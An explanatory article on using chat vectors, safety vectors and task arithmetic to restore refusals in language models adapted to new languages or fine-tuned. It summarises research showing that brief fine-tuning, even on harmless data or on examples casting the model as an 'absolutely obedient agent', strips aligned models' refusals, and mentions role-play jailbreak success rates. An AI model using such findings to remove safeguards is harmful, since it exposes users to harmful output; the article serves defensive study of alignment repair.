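# Restoring and transferring alignment in language models with chat vectors and safety vectors

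## What a weight-difference vector is and why aligned models lose their refusals

A weight-difference vector is the list of numbers produced by subtracting one neural network's weights from those of another with the same architecture. A language model's weights are the numbers, often several billion, that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces. If the only difference between two models is that one had extra training, the vector shows how that training changed the weights. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute the vector and add it to a third model.

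Researchers use two kinds of weight-difference vector to give a model safe behaviour without retraining it. A chat vector is the weights of an aligned model minus those of its base model. It carries both instruction following and refusals, and researchers mainly use it on models further trained in a new language or subject. A safety vector is a narrower difference, meant to carry little besides the refusal of harmful requests. It is for models whose refusals later training has weakened.

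### Base models, aligned models and adapters

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful ones. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers, and usually on human preferences between answers, until it does both. The result is an aligned model, which companies tend to release under names like "Chat" or "Instruct".

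Training usually continues after this. Continual pretraining resumes next-token prediction on new text, for example in Korean. Downstream fine-tuning trains an aligned model on a narrower task, such as school mathematics or customer service, with data that may be harmless or harmful.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so many people train a LoRA adapter instead. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough, and at rank four the stored update took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. BA has the same shape as W₀, so one can add it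 to W₀ and run the merged model with no extra computation, or subtract it again to recover the original. An adapter is in effect a weight difference stored compactly, so the arithmetic below applies to it too.

### Task arithmetic

The general method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They gave the name task vector to the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its pretrained original, and they edited models with the rule

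new weights = old weights + λ × vector

where λ is the coefficient. They chose it by trying several values and keeping the one that did best on held-out validation data. Adding a single vector to its own original with λ = 1 simply reproduces the fine-tuned model.

An imaginary model with two weights is enough to show the procedure for a chat vector:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
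| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Aligned model | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Chat vector (aligned minus base) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Base model after continual pretraining | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Continually pretrained model plus chat vector | 1.7 | 2.4 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, the last row would be 1.45 and 2.5. The final model, (1.7, 2.4), can also be seen as the base model plus the change from continual pretraining, (0.2, 0.6), and the change from alignment, (0.5, −0.2). No training run reached the final weights, so whether the model works has to be tested.

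Ilharco and colleagues tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight image-classification tasks and added the resulting vectors. Adding two vectors gave a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. With all eight, the figure was 91.2%.

Subtracting a vector, or negation, is more relevant to safety. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left both figures at their original values, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not just on disturbing the weights. Training the model directly to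 do worse on toxic text also removed the toxicity, but it wrecked the model, raising perplexity above ten billion. RESTA, a later method for repairing fine-tuned models, also trains a model to misbehave in order to isolate the resulting change in its weights.

If A is to B as C is to D, the vector for D can be estimated as the vector for C plus the vector for B minus the vector for A. The team used this method to build a classifier of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data, using labelled Amazon reviews and unlabelled text from both sites. With the smallest text model they tried, the classifier reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for one trained on Amazon alone and 91.1% for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews. A chat vector fits the same pattern because the base model is to the aligned model as the continually pretrained model is to the model one wants. The base model's own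 vector is zero, so the estimate is just the sum of the vectors for the aligned and continually pretrained models.

Adding a weight-difference vector changes the model's weights once, before the model runs, whereas adding a steering vector changes its internal activations while it processes a prompt.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Subtraction pairs each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in the other, so both models need the same number of layers and the same widths. Even then, weights in the same position may not correspond. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain this through a symmetry of neural networks. The hidden units in a layer can be reordered, and their incoming and outgoing connections rearranged to match, without changing the function the network computes. A network with L hidden layers of n units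 each has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements, and two models that started from different random weights will end up with unrelated ones.

Suppose the two weights in the table belong to two interchangeable units, and a second base model has them in the opposite order, (2.0, 1.0). The second model behaves identically, but its chat vector should be (−0.2, 0.5). Adding the original vector, (0.5, −0.2), would give each unit the change meant for the other.

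Fine-tuning from shared weights avoids this because each unit keeps roughly the role it learned in pretraining. It also keeps the models close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for averaging two trained models, the simplest kind of merging. The averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of the two original losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between the models. Models with a common ancestor usually lie in the same low-loss basin, and the loss stays low along the straight line between them.

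Two unrelated models may change their behaviour in similar ways when they receive the same training. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned six image-and-text models on eight tasks and compared how the match between images and prompts shifted. When different models learned the same task, their shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated directions), compared with 0.23 when one model learned different tasks. The models' weight updates share no coordinate system, however, so nobody can add one model's update directly to another's. In less extreme cases, such as a newer release of the same base model, only experiments can show whether an update transfers.

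### Why addition works at all

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly. For small enough changes, a network's output is approximately linear in its weights, so the effects of two changes roughly add.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this and found it insufficient. They replaced CLIP with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights and applied the same task vectors to both versions. With eight task vectors added together, the smallest real network averaged 71.4% accuracy and its linear version 57.1%, against 48.4% with no vector. The nonlinear part of the network's response therefore accounted for much of the accuracy gain. However, the linear version kept more of its own single-task accuracy when the vectors were combined, 81.9% against 76.5%, which suggests less interference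 between them.

What addition needs, on their account, is weight disentanglement. Call the pretrained weights θ₀ and the task vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on, with coefficients α₁, α₂. A model f is disentangled if, for every input x,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + …

where each g with a task number is zero on every input outside that task, and g₀ is zero on every input inside any of them. Each vector then changes the output on its own inputs and nowhere else. One can measure the departure from this ideal by counting how often the model with both vectors gives a different prediction from the model with only the relevant one. In CLIP the error was small in a region around the pretrained weights and grew once the coefficients passed 1. Networks with random weights did not have the property at all, so it must arise during pretraining.

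Later work has looked for a cause of disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that disentanglement describes the desired outcome without explaining it, and proposes a property of the model that would produce both disentanglement and perpendicular weight vectors. Ilharco and colleagues had already noticed that vectors for different tasks tend to be nearly perpendicular. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) studies internal features instead, and finds that adding two vectors to a model gives features that are approximately the sum of those each vector produces alone.

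The definition of disentanglement assumes that tasks have separate inputs, as photographs of cars and handwritten digits do. This assumption can fail for refusals, because continual pretraining and alignment both change how a model responds to a request in Korean for help with fraud. Disentanglement offers no guarantee for such requests, and a chat vector has to work on them.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

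Studies in this area often report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. The unsafe rate is the share of its responses that a judge, now usually another language model, labels harmful. Papers often use the names interchangeably, but the rates can differ. If a model complies with a request for hateful text but writes something innocuous, the response counts only toward the attack success rate.

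In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning on a few examples can make an aligned model comply with harmful requests. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5, and reported the share that received a 5, the most harmful score. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, for under 20 cents, and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no toxic content, which trained the model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent", weakened safety about as much.

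Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful data, and this result is more troubling for ordinary users. Qi and colleagues trained the same models for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of everyday instructions and answers, and saw refusals weaken each time. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened them further.

The finding has held up on newer models, with qualifications. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with as few as 100 Alpaca examples:

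| Source | Aligned model | Harmless training on Alpaca | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | one pass, OpenAI's service | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | one pass, all weights | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
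| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 100 examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |

Guo and colleagues trained on each example five times, at a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, and counted every response that their judge called unsafe. Their recipe also damaged the model's general abilities. With 100 examples and all weights trained, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%. Their results are therefore not evidence that models became more fragile between 2023 and 2026.

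LoRA clearly reduces safety loss when data is scarce, but does not reliably prevent it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety losses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on school mathematics. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, and harmful answers became substantially more common for each combination of model and dataset. When they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, most of this increase disappeared. The content or style of the new answers seems to matter more than the mechanics of training.

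Safety fell less in an audit of published fine-tunes, which Han and Takahashi (2026) report in *Safety Direction Adapter*. The audit covered public derivatives of two small models. Eight Llama 3.2 1B checkpoints scored on average 4.9 points below the aligned original on safety, but one of them is the base model, which scored 17.5 points lower; the other seven averaged about 3 points lower. Four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B scored slightly above their original on safety, partly because they refused more requests of all kinds, including far more harmless ones. The one with the largest safety gain (18.5 points) lost nearly 30 points on harmless prompts. The selection favours well-documented models and includes some built for safety work. Harmless fine-tuning can strip an aligned model of most of its refusals, but a given fine-tune may have lost few, so its owner has to measure the loss.

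### What fine-tuning does to the refusal

There are competing explanations for why fine-tuning makes aligned models lose their refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes, among other explanations, a "safe basin" around the aligned weights, which fine-tuning leaves when the best weights for the new task lie outside it. Another explanation is that a minority of training examples cause the loss because their gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so conflict makes the loss worse but isn't necessary for it.

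They think the model still detects harmful requests, but that this no longer controls the output. When they read off the model's provisional next word at each layer, they found that the refusal signal still rises after fine-tuning, but the compliance signal rises earlier and ends higher. They also copied the aligned model's final-layer activations into the damaged model and recovered 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing. This is weak evidence, because almost no computation remains after the final layer, so a result near 100% is almost guaranteed. The ease of repair is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples had damaged the model, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that take speech and sound as input also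 still detect harm when their refusals are suppressed.

If that is right, a repair has to shift a balance near the output but does not have to rebuild the model's knowledge of what is harmful. A fixed vector from another training run could plausibly make that shift.

### Measuring a repair

The recovery fraction states how much of the lost safety a repair wins back:

recovery fraction = 1 − (unsafe rate after repair − original rate) / (rate after fine-tuning − original rate)

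Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. If a repair lowered it to 4.0%, the fraction would be 1 − 3.7/15.8, or about 0.77. A value of 1 means the repair restored the original rate, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it raised the rate further.

The recovery fraction becomes unstable when fine-tuning did little damage, because its denominator is then close to zero. Han and Takahashi, who use an equivalent measure on safety scores, compute it only where the gap exceeds one point. A recovery fraction from a single run also depends on the random seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly several times, changing only the seed, and after four passes the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%.

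The fraction can exceed 1. Han and Takahashi report 173% for their own repair on the Llama derivatives, meaning the repaired models scored safer than the aligned original. A model that refuses every request would also score 1 or more, so the fraction means little without a figure for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

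## Adding a chat vector to a model trained on a new language

Most open-weight language models are trained mainly on English text. A developer who wants an assistant in Traditional Chinese therefore often takes an English-centred base model and continues its pretraining on Chinese text. The resulting model writes better Chinese but is still a base model. Developers conventionally then align it from scratch in Chinese. Few languages have the instruction and preference data for this, and training on preferences is costly and technically difficult even with the data. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing this training with a chat vector from a model that another developer has already aligned.

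### The procedure

1. Continue pretraining the base model on ordinary text in the new language.
2. Subtract the original base model's weights from those of its aligned version. The difference is the chat vector.
3. Add the chat vector to the continually pretrained model.

Only the first step involves training. Huang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 in most of their tests.

If instruction data exists in the new language, the developer can also fine-tune the continually pretrained model on it before adding the same chat vector. The final weights are then the base weights plus the changes from continual pretraining, the changes from fine-tuning, and the chat vector.

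Adding a chat vector is more complicated when the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, has changed. The embedding matrix holds a set of weights for each input token, and the output layer holds a set for each output token. Developers often add tokens for a new language, which makes both matrices larger than those of the original models, so the new entries have no counterpart in the chat vector. Huang and colleagues left out both matrices and added the vector only to the layers in between, whose shapes had not changed.

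### The Traditional Chinese experiment

For their main test, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports, academic abstracts and similar sources. They also had GPT-4 generate about 80,000 pairs of prompts and answers in Chinese for fine-tuning. They then built three versions of the Chinese-trained model, one with the chat vector, one with fine-tuning and one with both. As a further baseline, they gave the aligned model, Llama-2-chat, the same Chinese text and fine-tuning. The chat vector would have been unnecessary if Llama-2-chat's alignment had survived this training.

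To measure quality, they translated 80 general questions into Chinese and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 0 to 10, with GPT-4's own answer counting as a 10. To measure safety, they drew 200 prompts from each of seven categories of a Chinese benchmark and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each response was safe. They also tried 1,000 prompts that use role play to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | GPT-4 score | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crimes | Unsafe, mean of seven categories | Unsafe, role play |
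|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text, then chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |
| Chinese text, then fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Chinese text, fine-tuning, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama-2-chat, then Chinese text and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 31.3% |

The vector alone beat fine-tuning on both quality and safety, even though GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning data and did the grading, which should have favoured the fine-tuned model. Combining the vector with fine-tuning worked best on most measures. Starting from Llama-2-chat gave a much safer model than fine-tuning the Chinese base model, but that model still answered more of the prompts about crime than either model with the vector.

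The gains were large for insults, discrimination, crime and privacy, where the fine-tuned model had been weakest. On physical harm, the fine-tuned model already gave unsafe answers to just 1.5% of the 200 prompts. The model with only the vector did worse, at 5.5%, but this is a difference of eight answers. Role-play attacks still succeeded in nearly a third of attempts against the model that was fine-tuned before the vector was added, a higher rate than with the vector alone.

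The vector also made the model's continuations of toxic text less toxic. Their average score on Perspective API, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1, fell from 0.16 to 0.07 for Chinese text, compared with 0.09 after fine-tuning. On English prompts, it fell from 0.32 to 0.08.

These results show that a chat vector can do better than fine-tuning on a modest dataset, but not that it matches full alignment in Chinese. Huang and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because they had no access to the preference data behind Llama-2-chat. They relied on automatic judges throughout and did not test for over-refusal. They also did not report Llama-2-chat's own unsafe rate on the Chinese prompts, which is needed to calculate a recovery fraction.

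### Knowledge retention, Korean and Mistral

Adding a large vector to a model could damage what it has just learned. Huang and colleagues tested for this on a 7B version of Llama 2 with TMMLU+, a set of multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese covering 66 subjects. The continually pretrained model scored 25.9%, the model with the chat vector 26.9% and the fine-tuned model 27.3%. The vector did no visible harm, but guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%, so the model had little measurable knowledge to lose.

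Their test of language ability is more informative. They put the same 80 questions to the 7B models in English and Chinese:

| Model | Score in English | Score in Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 7.91 | 5.23 |
| Chinese text, then fine-tuning | 1.64 | 6.33 |
| Chinese text, then chat vector | 7.04 | 6.58 |

Fine-tuning on Chinese instructions almost eliminated the model's ability to answer in English, while adding the chat vector preserved most of it and gave slightly better Chinese. Adding the vector first and fine-tuning afterwards scored 6.49 in Chinese, no better than the vector alone. The team did not test the safety of this order, but even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, which is a good reason to add the vector last.

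The method also worked with other models. Vectors from two other chat versions of Llama 2, Tulu 2 and Xwin, gave the Chinese model scores of 6.85 and 7.28, close to the 7.03 from Llama-2-chat. A Korean version of Llama 2 7B scored 6.08 with the Llama-2-chat vector, while a fine-tuned Korean version scored 4.15. Breeze, a 7B model that MediaTek made by training Mistral on Traditional Chinese, has a different vocabulary from Mistral, so the team left out the embeddings and output layer and set the coefficient to 0.5. Breeze scored 7.77 with Mistral's chat vector, higher than MediaTek's own instruct version, which scored 7.34.

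All these scores measure the quality of ordinary answers. The team did not repeat the safety tests on the Korean model or on Breeze, so the evidence that the vector restores refusals comes from the Chinese versions of Llama.

### Answers in the wrong language

A chat vector can also make a model answer in English when the user writes in another language. The problem was worst in Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which another team had adapted to Chinese. Huang and colleagues tested it with and without the vector, along with Chinese-Alpaca 13B, its fine-tuned version:

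| Model | Coefficient | General questions answered in Chinese | Safety prompts answered in Chinese | Unsafe, insults | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA | 1 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 2.5% | 7.07 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.5 | 100% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 4.61 |
| Chinese-Alpaca (fine-tuned) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 7.58 |
| Chinese-Alpaca (fine-tuned) | 1 | 66.3% | 48.1% | 2.0% | 7.86 |
| Chinese-Alpaca (fine-tuned) | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 7.89 |

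With the chat vector added at full strength, Chinese-LLaMA answered in Chinese for only 20.9% of the safety prompts, a far smaller share than for the general questions. A plausible reason is that Llama-2-chat learned to refuse mostly from English examples, so the vector makes standard English refusal phrases more likely as well as refusal itself. In one example from the team's own Chinese Llama, a user asks in Chinese how to obtain drugs and the model declines in English.

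Chinese-LLaMA answered most of the safety prompts in English, and the judge counts an English refusal as safe. Its 2.5% unsafe rate therefore does not show that the model can refuse in Chinese.

Halving the coefficient brought the answers back into Chinese but removed much of the alignment. The unsafe rate on insults rose to 47.5%, and the quality score dropped from 7.07 to 4.61. For this model, no tested coefficient gave both Chinese answers and reliable refusals.

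When the model had already been fine-tuned, adding the vector at half strength solved both problems. Chinese-Alpaca then answered every prompt in Chinese and had an unsafe rate of 1.5% on insults. However, its rate was only 5.0% before the addition, which left little room for improvement. The Chinese Llama from the main experiment is a harder test because its fine-tuned version was unsafe on 66% of insult prompts. Adding the full-strength vector to that version cut the rate to 7.5%, and the model answered all of the safety prompts in Chinese. Without fine-tuning, the same model answered only 62.6% of them in Chinese. Some instruction data in the new language appears to make the model answer in that language without cancelling the vector's effect on refusals.

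The problem does not affect every model. The Korean model answered all 80 general questions in Korean with the full vector and no fine-tuning. A developer can easily check for the problem by running a language detector over the answers, as Huang and colleagues did, provided the test includes both harmful and ordinary prompts.

### Adapting the aligned model directly

Computing a chat vector requires the base model, but some developers publish only the aligned one, as Microsoft did with Phi-4 and LG with EXAONE 3.5. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ElChat, which starts from the aligned model and needs only plain text in the new language.

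ElChat also expands the vocabulary. Models split text in poorly represented languages into many small tokens, which makes them slow. Amharic takes roughly three and a half times as many steps in Qwen2.5 with the original vocabulary as with an expanded one. The method works as follows:

1. Train a tokenizer on text in the new language and add its 10,000 most frequent new tokens to the model's vocabulary. The starting weights for each new token are the average of those for the old tokens that previously spelled it.
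2. Continue training the aligned model on plain text. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 500 million tokens and updated only the embeddings, the output layer, and the first two and last two layers in between.
3. Merge the trained layers with the corresponding layers of the original aligned model, leaving out the embeddings and output layer.
4. Copy back the original weights for the special tokens that mark the start and end of each turn in a conversation.

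The merging step is closely related to task arithmetic. If α is the share of the adapted model in a simple weighted average, then

α × adapted + (1 − α) × original = original + α × (adapted − original)

The result is the aligned model plus a language vector with coefficient α. Yamaguchi and colleagues interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line, but found that simple averaging gave similar results. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they weighted the adapted model at 0.7 in the first and last layers and 0.5 in the layers next to them.

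They compared ElChat with a chat vector in seven languages: Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. Both methods used the expanded vocabulary. Because few tests of instruction following exist in these languages, they ran most of them in English. The table shows averages across the seven adapted models, for IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

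| Base family | Test | Original aligned model | Chat vector | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 70% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 73% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 84% | 33% | 58% |

The chat vector restored much less of the original ability than Huang and colleagues' results suggest. It did even worse on the newer Qwen3 14B. In Amharic, the adapted base model scored 27% on IFEval, and adding the chat vector lowered that to 24%, while ElChat reached 59% and the original aligned model 65%.

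The chat vector was more competitive with ElChat in the new languages. Qwen2.5 with the chat vector solved 60% of school mathematics problems in Bengali, compared with 46% for ElChat and 23% for the original model. ElChat scored higher in Telugu, by 35% to 27%, and in both languages with Llama 3.1. On translation, summarisation and multiple-choice tests, each method scored higher in about half the comparisons.

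The chat vector's poor results may be partly due to the tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A base model has usually had little training on these tokens, and a chat vector without embeddings omits whatever the aligned model learned about them. ElChat copies the weights for these tokens from the aligned model. When Yamaguchi and colleagues left out that step, ElChat's average on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 fell from 58% to 37%, close to the chat vector's 33%. The same step could easily be added to the chat vector procedure when the vocabulary has changed.

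ElChat evaluates safety with translated versions of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and of ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to benign and hateful sentences. None of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. On ToxiGen, where higher scores are safer, the aligned Llama 3.1 scored between 7% and 12% in the seven languages, and the same model scored between 17% and 23% after training on plain text alone. That training did not include safety training, so the improvement probably reflects a better grasp of the language. The model with the chat vector scored between 17% and 21%, which is therefore weak evidence about the vector's effect on safety.

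### Adding the language to the aligned model instead

A developer can instead add a language vector to the aligned model. To get this vector, the developer trains the base model on the new language and subtracts the original weights from the trained ones.

Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, did this for Galician, Swahili and Urdu with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained LoRA adapters in only the first ten and last two layers, on the theory that these layers convert between the new language and an internal representation closer to English. They then added the language vector to the aligned model with a coefficient of 0.7, chosen in a small experiment. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the new models beat the original aligned ones in all three languages. They were also better at mathematics in Swahili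 and Urdu, but worse in Galician, and they did worse on a broad knowledge test in Urdu and Galician.

Algebra shows how the two directions relate. Let B be the base weights, L the language vector and C the chat vector, with coefficients γ for the language and λ for chat:

- chat vector added to the new-language model: B + L + λC
- language vector added to the aligned model: B + C + γL

The first minus the second is (1 − γ)L − (1 − λ)C, so the two models are identical if both coefficients are 1. With any other coefficients, they can match only if L and C lie along the same line or one of them is zero, which is very unlikely for vectors with billions of entries from different kinds of training.

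In the earlier two-weight example, where the language vector L is (0.2, 0.6) and the chat vector C is (0.5, −0.2), adding all of C to the new-language model gives the same weights as adding all of L to the aligned model, (1.7, 2.4). Adding half of C to the new-language model gives (1.45, 2.5), whereas adding 0.7 of L to the aligned model gives (1.64, 2.22).

The coefficient weakens whichever vector is added. Huang and colleagues' half-strength models kept all of the language training and half of the alignment, because they added the chat vector. Owodunni and Kumar added the language vector instead, keeping all of the alignment and 70% of the language training. Their approach looks better for refusals, given what half strength did to Chinese-LLaMA, but the language vector can still interfere with refusals, and Owodunni and Kumar did not test safety.

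The two directions also give different results if the developer leaves the embeddings and output layer out of the vector. The result then keeps these matrices from the model the vector is added to, which is the new-language model for a chat vector and the aligned model for a language vector. The equivalence also doesn't hold for ElChat, because its language update comes from training the aligned model, and the same text would have changed the base model differently.

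In *Enemray*, Ahmed (2026) used the language-vector direction to build an assistant for Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania. Following Owodunni and Kumar's approach, Ahmed trained adapters in 12 of the 42 layers of Gemma 4 E4B and added the result to the instruction-tuned Gemma with a coefficient of 0.7, without testing other values. The training text was only 20.9 million tokens, less than 1% of what Huang and colleagues used for Chinese. The embeddings and output layer stayed frozen, which avoided any vocabulary mismatch. Ahmed then fine-tuned the model on about 46,500 conversations, including 273 on general tasks to help it retain its earlier abilities.

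Enemray translated from English into Hassaniya better than the other systems in the comparison, scoring 12.6 on spBLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 8.8 for the original Gemma. It kept most of Gemma's general ability:

| Test | Original instruction-tuned Gemma 4 E4B | Enemray |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6% | 89.4% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 68.8% | 62.8% |
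| Programming (HumanEval) | 88.4% | 74.4% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 92.0% | 91.2% |

Much of the loss in programming seems to come from shorter answers that show fewer intermediate steps. With its reasoning mode on, Enemray scored 87.8%. All of these figures are for the model after the final fine-tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of adding the language vector. Ahmed lists safety among the behaviours the method should preserve but reports no safety test.

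*ELO* (2026) describes a method that trains selected layers on a new language, adds a chat vector, and then fine-tunes the model on 31,000 conversations, half of them in English. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies the same subtraction and addition to reasoning ability. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes GaMS3, a Slovene model that was instead fine-tuned conventionally on more than 88,000 conversations, including 459 safety prompts in Slovene.

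### Testing refusals across languages

A chat vector comes from an aligned model, which may refuse harmful requests much less reliably in other languages than in English. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, translated 313 harmful English prompts into seven other languages and used a safety classifier to judge the responses. Llama 3.2 1B gave 6 unsafe responses in English and 179 in Bengali.

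Their remedy changes a small part of the model's weights so that harmful prompts in other languages produce internal activity more like that produced by their English versions. They first look for "safety neurons", which are units in the model's feed-forward layers that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. High-resource languages share many of these neurons with English, but low-resource languages share fewer, which may be why simply amplifying the English neurons helped some languages much more than others.

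For each layer, let X hold the inputs that harmful prompts in the weaker language produce, H the inputs from harmless prompts, and D the gap between the safety neurons' current activity and the English target. The method then finds the weight change Δ that minimises

‖XΔ − D‖² + a‖HΔ‖² + b‖Δ‖²

The first term closes the gap to English, the second limits the effect on harmless prompts and the third keeps the change small. The constants a and b set the balance between them. Δ must also have low rank, like a LoRA adapter. Without the limit on rank, the solution is

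Δ = (XᵀX + aHᵀH + bI)⁻¹XᵀD

where I is the identity matrix. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the best low-rank version, so the method needs no gradient training. The choice of rank made little difference. On Llama 3.2 1B, every rank tested from 4 to 512 left an average unsafe rate between 15% and 18%.

The table gives the number of unsafe responses out of 313 in four of the languages, and the average rate across all eight:

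| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew | Average, eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 149 | 179 | 109 | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, edited | 0 | 81 | 144 | 115 | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 79 | 110 | 39 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited | 4 | 34 | 65 | 46 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 39 | 98 | 48 | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, edited | 3 | 9 | 60 | 24 | 5.0% |

The edit substantially cut the average unsafe rate in each model, but responses in Bengali remained far less safe than those in English, and responses in Hebrew became slightly less safe in both Llama models. Capability usually fell only a little, but the drop was larger in Qwen2.5 3B, whose score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 47.2% to 44.9%. Liang and colleagues did not report over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of every kind, including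 harmless ones.

They also compared the edit with MPO, which trains a model on preference data in several languages. The edit worked better on the Llama models, and MPO worked better on the Qwen2.5 models. Using both was usually best. For Qwen2.5 7B, the number of unsafe responses in Bengali fell from 98 to 60 with the edit, 25 with MPO and 11 with both.

Unlike a chat vector, sparse editing cannot teach a base model to follow instructions, and it needs a model that already refuses in English. One could in principle apply it after adding a chat vector, to strengthen refusals in the new language, but Liang and colleagues tested it only on existing aligned models and on versions trained with MPO. They criticise RESTA because its safety vector comes from training a model to misbehave and therefore depends on which harmful examples that training covers.

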